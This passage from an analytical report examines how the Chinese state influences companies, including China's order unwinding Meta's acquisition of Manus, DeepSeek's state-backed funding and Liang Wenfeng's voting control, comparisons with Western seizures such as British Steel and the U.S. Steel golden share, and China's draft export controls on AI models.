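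The law firm O'Melveny notes in *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) that Meta had already integrated Manus's operations by then. The separation took months. In June, Lee reported in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026) that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with the start-up.

In August Manus told users that it would become independent again and would delete the data that some of them had generated since the day of the acquisition, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). Those users could save a copy on 23 August and restore it on 25 August.

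Chambers doubts that anyone can fully reverse a merger of two AI businesses. Shares can go back to their old owners, but a company can't easily prove it has deleted every copy of shared data, and Meta's engineers will remember what they learned over four months.

### How Chinese law reached a Singapore company

China's Foreign Investment Law covers foreign investment made in China "directly or indirectly". Under security review rules in force since 2021, the government can examine a purchase that gives a foreign investor control of a Chinese business in key technologies or important internet services. The Beijing lawyer Zhou (2026) explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that an investor has control if it owns more than half the shares, has enough votes to sway major decisions, or can otherwise influence the company's staff, finances or technology. If the government prohibits a deal that has already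 closed, the parties must undo it.

But Meta is American and bought a company in Singapore. Chambers reconstructs how the office probably connected the purchase to China:

1. Engineers in Beijing built the early version of Manus, so the project began in China.
2. The legal owner and the headquarters changed in 2025, but the product, the technology and much of the team stayed the same.
3. The office therefore treated Manus as one continuous project. Its decision refers to the "Manus project" and not to shares in any particular company.
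4. Meta's purchase gave a foreign investor control of that project, which made it an indirect investment in China.

Step 3 is the weakest. The law concerns investment in China, and if the staff and technology had lawfully left before Meta arrived, there was arguably nothing left in China to invest in. But Meta could hardly have promised to close the Chinese operations if none remained. The office did not explain how much of a connection to China brings a company under the law, so other founders who have moved abroad cannot tell whether their companies are covered.

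Zhou attributes the order to worries about technology exports, Chinese data and an attempt to evade regulation by moving to Singapore. These motives are plausible, but the commerce ministry listed exports and data only as matters to examine, and the government has published no finding that Manus or Meta broke the rules on either. The security review is the only procedure the government is known to have applied.

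Meta could not challenge the decision in court because the Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final. The owner of an insurer under takeover, by contrast, has the right to sue, though with poor prospects of winning.

A foreign buyer's best chance of saving a deal is before the decision, when it can consult the office ahead of filing, change the deal during the review, or accept conditions. Chambers infers that the government probably held talks with the parties and failed to reach agreement, since it rarely acts without warning. That may be right, but the decision does not mention any talks. Meta had already closed the deal, so it had less to offer.

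### Why Meta and the founders complied

A Chinese agency had influence over the people who ran Manus, though it could not send officials to Singapore to take back the company's shares. In March 2026 the NDRC summoned Xiao and his co-founder Ji Yichao, who were based in Singapore, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of the foreign investment rules, then barred them from leaving China, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says (2)* (2026).

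This has not been confirmed as a formal exit ban. According to Chambers, The Wall Street Journal described it as guidance to stay for the time being. A foreign ministry spokesman said he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026). The commerce ministry gave a similar answer a week later.

The difference between advice to stay in China and a formal exit ban probably mattered little to Xiao and Ji, since a founder who tries to leave against the NDRC's advice can expect a ban. China's exit and entry law lets government departments stop a citizen from leaving on national security grounds, so the agency would not have needed a criminal case. It is unclear whether the two men can now travel freely.

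The restriction also weakened Meta's position. If Meta had defied the order, it would have owned an AI company whose founders could not come to work. Meta had other interests in China too. Its social networks are blocked there, but roughly a tenth of its revenue comes from advertising by Chinese companies that sell abroad.

Chee Hong Tat, a Singaporean government minister, said in July that China had broken no local law by blocking Meta's purchase of Manus, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). He added that a company's home country decides, on national security grounds, whether it may relocate to Singapore. He evidently regarded China as Manus's home country, although the company that Meta bought was Singaporean.

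No public evidence shows which of these pressures mattered most to Meta. The founders' situation seems the most important, because it gave Beijing leverage over Manus regardless of where the company was registered. A parent company in Singapore or the Cayman Islands therefore gives little protection to a developer whose leading researchers live in China or regularly return there.

### Manus after the separation

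Manus resumed independent operations under its original founding team, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). In October it raised more than $500 million. The investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and the existing investors Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund took part, as AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reported. (The headline gives the amount in Singapore dollars.)

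The round reportedly valued Manus at $4 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*). That is about twice what Meta is thought to have paid, so the order does not seem to have damaged the business. But the owners have lost the completed sale that Meta offered, and the new valuation is only an estimate until someone buys their shares. They also can no longer count on selling to a large American company.

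Manus is also reopening its Beijing office and hiring heavily, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). So some of the work that left China in 2025 is returning. Nobody has reported that officials required this, and Manus could have commercial reasons, such as Beijing's large supply of AI engineers.

The government has since made such moves harder with new regulations on outbound investment, which took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Cheng's *Beijing clarifies outbound investment rules after Manus deal block* (2026). In November the same security review office barred the Japanese company SoftBank from buying the Chinese robotics business of the Swiss group ABB, according to EconoTimes' *China Blocks SoftBank’s Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* (2026). That was a more ordinary use of the office's power, since the business was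 plainly in China. Pressure on AI developers such as StepFun to give up their offshore parents has a similar effect, because a company with a Chinese parent cannot be sold abroad without China's consent.

### Travel limits on AI researchers

Officials were trying to keep AI specialists in China a year before the Manus founders went to Beijing. In February 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities feared that these people might reveal confidential information about China's progress, according to the summary of the article in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025). They also feared that the United States might detain executives and use them as bargaining chips.

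Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek and Alibaba have their headquarters, gave companies instructions directly rather than issuing a formal ban, according to The Decoder. The instructions also covered executives in robotics and other sensitive industries. The government reportedly worried that skilled people would move abroad for good and that American companies would obtain Chinese technology through acquisitions or licences, a risk that Meta's purchase of Manus later raised.

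Some travel limits may come from employers. In March 2025 the press reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund from which DeepSeek grew, was holding the passports of some DeepSeek employees. A company might do this to protect its secrets or because officials asked it to, and outsiders cannot tell which applies here.

These reports rely mostly on anonymous sources, so it is hard to say how many people the travel limits affect or how strictly officials apply them. The limits still matter for control of an AI company, because researchers who cannot travel freely will find it harder to take a job abroad, and a founder who might lose that freedom has a personal reason to cooperate with officials.

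### DeepSeek takes outside money

DeepSeek had no outside investors until June 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had funded its research with money from High-Flyer. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang led the first funding round himself, with about 20 billion yuan of his own money. Before the round, there was speculation that the state's Big Fund for chips would lead it.

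The state contributed only about 0.98 billion yuan, or 1.9 percent of the total investment, through the national AI fund, which the government set up in 2025 with about 60 billion yuan. Tencent invested about ten times as much as the state.

A second round followed within months. DeepSeek at first wanted 50 billion yuan but raised its target twice because so many investors were interested. State-owned capital supplied 27 percent of the money this time, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*. The table combines the figures in that article with those in 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, and Jiang:

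| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised (yuan) | about 51 billion | about 105.5 billion |
| Value of DeepSeek afterwards (yuan) | 330 to 400 billion | 615.5 billion |
| Largest investors (yuan) | Liang, about 20 billion; Tencent, about 10 billion | Tencent and the battery maker CATL, about 10 billion each |
| Known state money | about 1.9% | 27% |
| Votes for outside investors | National AI fund only, reportedly | None |

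DeepSeek has not confirmed these amounts. The official company register lists each investor's stake but not the price paid, and the totals come from press reports. The figure of 27 percent still looks about right. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨 2026) lists each investor's contribution. China Mobile, China Telecom, a unit of the state-backed broker CITIC Securities, two entities linked to the investment bank CICC and one linked to the insurer China Life together supplied almost 25 percent. Smaller state holdings in other funds could easily account for the rest.

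### How Liang keeps the votes

The investors in the second round do not own DeepSeek shares directly. They put their money into a limited partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, which owns the shares for them:

```
31 investors, including Tencent, CATL and China Mobile
        |  supply the money
Hangzhou Chengyan (limited partnership)
        |  run by Hangzhou Chengce, which is 99% Liang's
        |  owns 17.265% of DeepSeek
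Hangzhou DeepSeek (operating company)
```

The general partner makes the partnership's decisions, as in the funds that bought Tsinghua Unigroup. Liang owns 99 percent of the general partner, Hangzhou Chengce, which decides how the partnership votes its 17.265 percent of DeepSeek. If every state investor wanted DeepSeek to delay a new model, Liang could still vote the shares they had paid for against the delay.

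DeepSeek used a similar partnership in the first round. The Business Times' *China's DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026) reports that investors had to invest through it. Only the national AI fund invested outside the partnership. 郑 reports that the other investors had no votes, which implies that the fund did.

Liang would control the company even without the partnerships. He holds about 67.42 percent of DeepSeek directly and indirectly, according to an estimate in IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). That is just above the two-thirds needed to amend the charter. If the estimate covers only his own economic interest, the second partnership would raise his voting share to almost 85 percent.

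### What the state's money bought

It would be a mistake to read 27 percent as the state's share of DeepSeek. It is the state's share of the money raised in one round, and that round bought only about a sixth of the company. China Mobile's stake shows how the calculation works:

- China Mobile supplied 7.65 percent of the partnership's capital.
- The partnership owns 17.265 percent of DeepSeek.
- China Mobile's interest is therefore 7.65 percent of 17.265 percent, or about 1.3 percent of DeepSeek.
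- At a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, that interest is worth about 8 billion yuan.
- It carries no votes at DeepSeek.

The same sum for all the state investors together, 27 percent of 17.265 percent, gives about 4.7 percent of DeepSeek, again without votes.

The national AI fund's stake is much smaller. Its 0.98 billion yuan would have bought between 0.25 and 0.3 percent of DeepSeek in June, depending on which valuation is right, and the second round reduced this to between 0.2 and 0.25 percent. The fund has too few votes to block anything on its own unless DeepSeek's charter gives it special rights, like those that came with the state's 1 percent stake in a ByteDance subsidiary, and no such rights are publicly known.

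A direct stake may still give its holder more information. Under the Company Law, a shareholder in a limited liability company can read the minutes of shareholders' meetings and ask to inspect the accounts. An investor in the partnership holds its interest in DeepSeek indirectly, and 杨 reports that those in the second round received relatively little material about the company. The national AI fund may therefore be able to learn more from its 0.2 percent than China Mobile can from an interest about six times as large.

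### Who had the stronger hand

DeepSeek set the terms of the second funding round. It vetted the people behind the investment funds and turned at least one away. Some investors asked for better conditions through their fund managers and were told the terms were not negotiable, according to 杨. One state-owned investor stayed out because its rules barred it from such a structure.

The terms suggest that the state investors invested mainly as ordinary shareholders. They paid the market price and accepted having no voting rights, the opposite of the state's terms at ByteDance. Threatening to withdraw would have given them little leverage, because DeepSeek had more offers than it could accept. A developer running out of money would be in a much weaker position.

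The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* emphasises that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined the round. These investors may well have influence beyond their shareholdings. China Mobile and China Telecom run data centres and sell cloud services to companies across the country, so they could become important suppliers and distributors for DeepSeek. Liang would have to consider their wishes even though they cannot outvote him.

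The state's role will grow if DeepSeek goes public. The company has reportedly hired CITIC Securities, whose investment unit is also one of its new investors, to prepare a listing in Shanghai. It plans to apply by the end of 2026 and begin trading in 2027. The listing needs approval from the stock exchange and the CSRC. A regulator that wanted something from DeepSeek would have the most influence shortly before trading began. Ant Group lost its listing two days before its shares were due to start trading.

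### Pressure to use Chinese chips

Officials influenced DeepSeek's research before the state owned any of the company. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of chips from the American company Nvidia. DeepSeek tried, and Huawei sent engineers to help, but the training runs kept failing. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for running the model, and the release was delayed.

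This appears to be a case of window guidance, like the cooking oil price freeze of 2010. The officials held no shares, had no director on the board and published no order, but they still persuaded DeepSeek to change how it trained a model, a more important decision than most minority shareholders ever influence. But Huawei's chips did not work for the training, and DeepSeek is not known to have suffered any penalty for returning to Nvidia's. The account comes from anonymous sources, and DeepSeek may also have had its own reason to try Huawei's chips, since American export controls made the supply of Nvidia's uncertain.

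## Speed and procedure compared with Western seizures

Western governments can sometimes take control of a company faster than Beijing does. The British Parliament passed a law letting the government take control of British Steel in a single day in April 2025, whereas Chinese regulators took over Anbang eight months after police had detained its founder. The bigger differences come after the owner has lost control, when an owner in China has less chance of winning in court and may be in custody.

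### The Western cases

Silicon Valley Bank, which served American start-ups, disclosed a $1.8 billion loss on a Wednesday in March 2023 and was under state control by Friday, according to SiliconANGLE's *Financial regulators close Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). California's regulator acted because the bank was insolvent and short of cash, S&P Global (2023) reported. Nine days after the seizure, the Swiss government pushed Credit Suisse into a merger with its rival UBS without a shareholder vote, a forced sale in which the state never ran the bank.

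Britain took control of British Steel after its Chinese owner, Jingye, planned to close the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe (Martin, 2026, *China firm seeks damages over state control of British Steel*). At Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, a minister gained the power to block company decisions, and a court separately suspended the chief executive. The oldest case is from April 1952, when President Truman seized American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War.

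### Two measures of speed

Speed can be measured as the time until the owner lost control, counted either from the first known official action in the affair, excluding routine supervision, or from the public announcement.

| Case | First official action | Announced | Control passed | From first action | From announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anbang | Police detain founder, June 2017 | 23 February 2018 | 23 February 2018 | About 8 months | Same day |
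| Baoshang Bank | Founder taken from Hong Kong, January 2017 | 24 May 2019 | 24 May 2019 | 28 months | Same day |
| HNA | Province decides to send officials, about 21 February 2020 | 29 February 2020 | 29 February 2020 or soon after | About 8 days | Same day or soon after |
| Tsinghua Unigroup | Court orders reorganisation, July 2021 | July 2021 | 11 July 2022 | 12 months | 12 months |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Regulator closes bank, 10 March 2023 | 10 March 2023 | 10 March 2023 | Same day | Same day |
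| Credit Suisse | Central bank offers loans, 15 March 2023 | 19 March 2023 | 12 June 2023 | 89 days | 85 days |
| British Steel | Government introduces bill, 12 April 2025 | 12 April 2025 | 12 April 2025 | Same day | Same day |
| Nexperia | Minister issues order, 30 September 2025 | 12 October 2025 | Early October 2025 | About a week or less | Before the announcement |
| US steel mills | Truman signs order, 8 April 1952 | 8 April 1952 | Midnight that night | Hours | Hours |

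The eight-month figure for Anbang is counted from Wu Xiaohui's detention. It would be nine months from the regulator's own inquiry in May 2017, 11 months from the start of the police investigation that March, and zero from the announcement, because the regulator announced the takeover on the day it took control.

China looks fast by the second measure, but most Western governments look just as fast. Any government that intends to seize a company has good reason to keep quiet until it is ready, since a warning gives the owner time to move money. The Dutch government announced its order 12 days after issuing it, according to Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm.

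By the first measure, the Chinese takeovers of financial firms were much slower than the Western seizures. But the comparison is a little unfair to China, because most of the Western cases were emergencies. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors were withdrawing their money, and a blast furnace is hard to restart once it cools. Anbang's policies fell due over three years, so officials had time to prepare.

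The result also depends on what counts as routine supervision. American supervisors formally criticised how Silicon Valley Bank managed its cash in November 2021, 16 months before it failed. At Baoshang, a task force discovered the missing 150 billion yuan in May 2017, and regulators waited two years before taking over the bank. If the time is measured from when officials first found the problem, the difference between the two cases is much smaller.

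China moves faster in some respects. Anbang's private owners lost their shares 40 days after the state takeover. Jingye remained the legal owner of British Steel for 460 days after losing control of it, until the British government nationalised the company on 16 July 2026.

Beijing was also quicker to review a foreign purchase. It ordered Meta to give up Manus less than four months after the deal closed. The American government took more than a year to block the Japanese company Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, and approved it five months later under a new president.

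Britain, the Netherlands and the United States can all act within days, as China did at HNA, so the common claim that China acts faster is wrong as a general rule.

### What the owner can do about it

| Case | Who decided | Legal instrument | Owner's remedy | How long control lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anbang | Insurance regulator | Insurance Law | Reconsideration or lawsuit | 2 years; a state fund still owned 98% in July 2026 |
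| Baoshang Bank | Central bank and banking regulator | Banking statutes | Reconsideration or lawsuit | 21 months, until a court declared it bankrupt |
| HNA | Provincial government, then a court | No statute for the working group; Enterprise Bankruptcy Law | Vote on the plan, which the court can override | About 26 months |
| Tsinghua Unigroup | Beijing court | Enterprise Bankruptcy Law | Vote on the plan, which the court can override | Permanent transfer |
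| Silicon Valley Bank | California regulator; federal deposit insurer as receiver | State and federal banking law | Lawsuit; claim against the receiver | 17 days, until its sale |
| Credit Suisse | Swiss government and financial regulator | Emergency ordinance | Lawsuit over the price; appeal by bondholders | Permanent transfer to UBS |
| British Steel | Parliament and business secretary | Special Act of 2025; nationalisation Act of 2026 | Judicial review; independent valuation; treaty claim | 15 months, then state ownership |
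| Nexperia | Economics minister; separately, an Amsterdam court | Goods Availability Act of 1952; company law | Judicial review; appeal | 50 days for the order; court measures still in force in November 2026 |
| US steel mills | President Truman | Executive order | Lawsuit | 55 days, until the Supreme Court ruled |

The steel companies sued Truman at once. On 2 June 1952 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that he had no power to take the mills, and he returned them. No owner is known to have won a comparable case against a Chinese financial takeover. But Truman had acted without a statute, and American judges defer much more to a president when Congress has authorised his actions.

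In October 2025, Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court also ruled against the government, finding that the regulator had lacked a sufficient legal basis to cancel about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's bonds when the bank collapsed. The regulator appealed. The government had again acted without a vote in parliament. Western owners probably have the best chance in court when there was no such vote, and a much weaker one when lawmakers have approved the seizure, as they did with British Steel.

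Western court review can also be slow and incomplete. Wingtech could ask a court to review the Dutch minister's order, but the order would stay in force during the review, according to Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025). Government orders in China also normally stay in force during court review.

Nexperia is the hardest of these cases to judge because a court did most of the harm to its owner, Wingtech. Some of Nexperia's directors asked the Amsterdam Court of Appeal to suspend the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controls Wingtech. The court agreed within hours, without first hearing the other side, according to AMS Advocaten's *Nexperia*. It also placed all but one of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator.

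The minister had issued his order at almost the same time. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says that the court acted independently. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* (February 2026) gives the court's own reasons, which were a badly handled conflict of interest and restrictions on the powers of European managers. The court also kept its measures in place after the minister suspended his order, which is good evidence that they did not depend on him.

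Wingtech still owns the shares, and the court left it in control of one so that it could attend shareholders' meetings and see company information. At Anbang, the takeover group assumed all the functions of the shareholders' meeting. But the Dutch court has also been severe. In November 2026 it ordered Wingtech to withdraw claims it had filed in a Chinese court and set penalties of up to €300 million for breaking the new restrictions, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*.

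American reviews of foreign purchases also leave owners little room to sue. *Ralls*, a 2014 case brought by a Chinese-owned company that had to give up its wind farms, is the main precedent. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a Harvard Law Review analysis, explains that a buyer is entitled to see the unclassified evidence and answer it. Courts cannot review the president's finding that a deal threatens security. Meta had even less protection in the Manus case, since the Chinese order gave no reasons and no court could review it.

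### Compensation

A Western owner may also end up with nothing. Under American law, a failed bank's shareholders receive money only after its depositors and other creditors, so they rarely get any. Credit Suisse's shareholders, however, received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs.

Jingye is expected to seek around £1 billion for British Steel, Martin reports. It paid about £70 million for the company in 2020 and says it later invested £1.2 billion. But the Scunthorpe plant was losing about £700,000 a day, or £255 million a year, and a buyer pays for future profits rather than past spending. An independent valuer will decide the amount, which a minister told Parliament "could be nil", according to Hansard's *British Steel* (2026). The valuer must also consider environmental liabilities, which could reduce the value further.

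The British procedure still differs from Anbang's. The Chinese regulator decided by itself that the private owners' capital was invalid, five weeks before a court convicted Wu. In Britain the government chooses a valuer, who makes the judgment. Jingye can also go outside the British system, and Jingye (2026) said that it had begun consultations under an investment treaty and might take the government to international arbitration. Such treaties protect foreign investors, so a Chinese founder could not use one against Beijing.

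### Disclosure

Western governments also keep some seizures secret at first. The Dutch government stayed silent about Nexperia for 12 days. British ministers nationalised British Steel outside working hours and brought the regulations into force before showing them to Parliament. The minister apologised in Parliament the same day, citing commercial and diplomatic sensitivities.

Chinese regulators announced the takeovers of Anbang and Baoshang immediately, and a central bank official later published a detailed account of Baoshang's failure. But regulators chose what to release, and the public learned only from anonymous sources how the guarantee applied to Baoshang's larger creditors.

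British ministers have less choice about what they disclose. They promised to update Parliament on British Steel every four sitting weeks while the special measures lasted, according to UK Parliament's *British Steel* (2026). The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, found that the intervention had cost £377 million by the end of January 2026. Jingye quotes that figure in its attack on the government.

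### Detention

None of the Western governments detained an owner to take the company. The official notes to the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* (2025) describe a prison sentence of up to two years for disobeying a minister's directions without a reasonable excuse. But a court would first have to convict the person, and the minister can take control of the assets instead.

Speed and procedure considerably affect an owner's ability to fight back. Jingye called the nationalisation "outright robbery" and was still demanding compensation in late August, according to *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment* (Arnoldi, 2026).

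Wingtech is suing Nexperia in China for 8 billion yuan and the return of control. A court in Dongguan has frozen 2.1 billion yuan of assets on Wingtech's behalf. Tomorrow Group also publicly attacked its regulators in 2020, but its founder had by then been in custody for more than three years and could not lead a campaign.

### The golden share in U.S. Steel

The American government acquired its first golden share in June 2025, as a condition of letting Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel. It resembles the special management share at ByteDance in form, but the rights cover different decisions:

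| | ByteDance's Beijing subsidiary | U.S. Steel |
|---|---|---|
| Financial stake | 1 percent, for 2 million yuan | None |
| Board | One of three directors | One director |
| Vetoes | Choice of editor-in-chief; content, according to people close to the company | Plant closures, moving the headquarters or jobs abroad, cuts to promised investment, some acquisitions |
| Holder | A company owned by three state bodies | President Trump; two government departments under later presidents |
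| Terms | Unpublished charter, obtained by the press | Main terms disclosed; full security agreement confidential |
| Known use of a veto | None | Stopped U.S. Steel from ending steel processing at a plant, September 2025 |

The American share gives the government more power over ordinary business than the Chinese share does. U.S. Steel needs the government's permission to close a mill, whereas ByteDance's other two directors can outvote the state's director on investment. China's share gives the government more power over what people read and watch. In the United States, a government veto over a news editor would probably violate the First Amendment.

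Washington has also used its share more openly than Beijing. The White House confirmed that it had blocked U.S. Steel's plan to stop processing at the Granite City plant in Illinois, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant*. Two months later, Trump (2025) named the government's director in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation Senior Vice President*, which the official gazette printed. By contrast, outsiders had to learn who ByteDance's state director was from company records.

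The Harvard Law Review analysis supports the American share, partly because the government can obtain one only with the company's consent. This is a weak defence because Nippon Steel needed approval for its purchase, much as ByteDance needed licences, and both accepted a state shareholder in return. Its better argument is that a veto is more flexible than a fixed ban, because the company can try to persuade the government not to use it. But that flexibility also gives officials leverage whenever the company wants to change its plans.

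### Washington's other stakes

The U.S. Steel share is unusual among the American government's recent holdings, most of which are ordinary investments or rights to buy shares. The largest is in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government agreed to pay $8.9 billion, from chip subsidies and a related security programme, for 9.9 percent of the company. By late October 2026 the shares were worth about $40.6 billion, according to *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026).

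Intel also gave the government the right to buy another 5 percent of the company at $20 a share if Intel's stake in its chip manufacturing business falls below 51 percent. With the shares trading at about $94, that would be a discount of nearly 80 percent, at the other shareholders' expense. This gives the government strong influence over whether Intel keeps that stake, even without a veto.

Some U.S. government stakes are in companies that work on AI. In June 2026 the Commerce Department awarded $500 million to SandboxAQ, which uses AI to discover materials, in return for a minority stake of unspecified size, according to *The updated list of Trump ownership stakes in private companies* (2026).

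No American agency publishes a full list of the government's stakes in companies. The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* (2026) includes pending deals and unused rights to buy shares, and a Cato analyst put the total at 40 companies in October. The Council on Foreign Relations counted 43 because it included investments by the government's development finance agency. Researchers therefore have to piece together Washington's holdings, as they do Beijing's, although American companies and agencies usually announce their deals.

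Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, describes the American government's stakes in companies as bids for control. That description fits U.S. Steel, and to some extent Intel, better than the research awards of October 2026, which gave the government non-voting shares. On paper, those awards are closer to the Chinese state's investment in DeepSeek than to its board seat at ByteDance.

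## How China could direct its frontier AI developers

The Chinese government already influences which AI services the public can use, which chips developers buy and, since October 2026, how developers send models abroad. These controls don't let officials choose what DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot or Zhipu trains. Officials would need the founder's cooperation to do that, or one of the stronger instruments from the earlier cases. Most of those instruments would work less well on an AI laboratory than on an insurer or an airline.

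### Services and chips

Since August 2023, companies have had to register with the CAC any generative AI service that could influence public opinion before offering it to the public in mainland China. Registration includes a security assessment, which mostly covers what a chatbot may tell its users. The rules exempt models that a company uses only internally. The CAC can therefore keep a chatbot off the market, but registration gives it no authority over a model still in training.

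Officials also do not seem to check new models for dangerous abilities, according to a contributor to ChinaTalk's newsletter article *China's Mythos Moment* (Mythos is an Anthropic model with unusual hacking skills). Moonshot released Kimi K3, a powerful open model, in July 2026 without any visible official scrutiny. The government may be preparing to look more closely. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Richard Chen, 2026) reported that month that the authorities had started building a safety test for large models.

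Beijing steers chip purchases through window guidance. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Such instructions matter because computing power is scarce in China, as BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026) explains, after the United States, Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking technology. But they also slow development of the models Beijing wants, which is probably why DeepSeek could return to Nvidia's chips after its training runs on Huawei's failed.

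### The October 2026 export rules

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export control catalogue. The catalogue has two parts, as CSET explains: technologies that nobody may export, and a longer list that companies may export only under restrictions. Public consultation closed on 15 November. Under the draft, which the commerce ministry explained in answers reproduced by JRJ, the treatment of a model depends on how it leaves the country:

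| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreign customers use a restricted model online or through an app | Not an export |
| A small version runs on a customer's own device | Not an export |
| A developer publishes a model openly | Automatic licence |
| A developer runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| A restricted model is installed on other servers abroad | Licence required |
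| A developer exports a model trained on China's "core data" | Banned |
| The technology is already public | Outside the rules |

An explainer from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, gives some of the numerical thresholds. They include more than 10²⁶ operations of computing, more than 2 trillion parameters, and abilities among the world's top ten. The first is high. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token, or word fragment:

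- Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters to process each token.
- Each token then costs about 600 billion operations.
- The model would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 167 trillion tokens.

Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025. The ranking threshold is therefore more likely to cover the best Chinese models, though its effect depends on whose ranking officials use. A model trained on "important data", a less sensitive category than core data, would need a licence whatever its size.

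While the ministries finish the rules, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. They must also register if the technology's owner or controller becomes foreign. Meta's purchase of Manus fits that description almost exactly, and a company that tried the same sale now would have to tell the commerce ministry first.

DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed this registration by 22 October. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes a translation in which the companies "obtained" rights to release and license their models. The Chinese original says only that they registered and then released and licensed their models. Registration gives the state information about what companies are doing, but a licence requirement would let it decide whether they may do it. *China won't stop its AI from going global*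 (2026) points out that DeepSeek's models were already available abroad.

The draft is much milder than the ideas officials had discussed that summer. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reported that the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reported that officials also asked whether to bar foreign factories from making advanced chips to Chinese designs. In October the ministry instead offered automatic licences for making chips abroad.

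Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian, an outlet tied to the state, that the draft included many of the companies' suggestions. The outlet has reason to stress this, but the change on chip production supports the lawyers' account.

As long as the licence for open models is automatic, developers decide what to release. If the ministry began to examine applications, it could block the release of a model's weights without owning a share in the company or changing its management.

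### Six stronger instruments

The table shows what each of the stronger instruments would give the state, starting with the one that changes a company least:

| Instrument | Model weights | Computing power | Researchers | Release decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special management share | None | None | None | Veto, if the charter grants one |
| Voting majority | Control through the board | Control of the company's own chips | Can hire and dismiss them | Control |
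| Pooled state computing power | Possible access on state servers | Control | Indirect, since they need chips | Can attach conditions |
| Working group | Access through managers | Control through managers | Can instruct them and seek exit bans | Control in practice |
| Change of owner | Ownership | Ownership | New employer, who may lose them | Control |
| Mobilisation law | Unclear | Can allocate or requisition it | Special working arrangements | Probably can restrict them |

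A special management share would be the easiest for the state to obtain, since the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) could ask for one when a developer registered a chatbot. But if the share had the same terms as ByteDance's, the other directors could outvote the state's director on the research budget, and no known company charter requires a developer to get the state's consent before publishing model weights.

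The state can gain a larger voting stake when a developer needs money or wants to list its shares. In 2026, DeepSeek did not need either badly enough to give state investors votes, but a start-up with falling sales and a large chip bill might. Even a majority stake guarantees little control unless the state uses its votes, and it did not do so at Tsinghua Unigroup under Zhao Weiguo.

None of the modern cases involved computing power. The nearest precedent is from the 1950s, when mills were still privately owned but depended on the state for cotton. If a new foreign embargo made chips scarcer, the government could buy most of the supply, put it in state data centres and allocate computing time to the projects it preferred. Developers would remain private and still choose their methods, but officials could favour a military project or refuse time to a developer that would not share its model.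 The state-owned companies China Mobile and China Telecom already run large data centres, so the government would not have to start from scratch.

A working group would reach every part of the company at once because it works through the managers. Working groups are usually sent in after a debt crisis, as at HNA, but a serious accident might also prompt one, for example if a developer's model disabled a hospital network. The officials could demand copies of the model weights, stop a release and assign staff to other work, but they would have difficulty knowing what to ask for.

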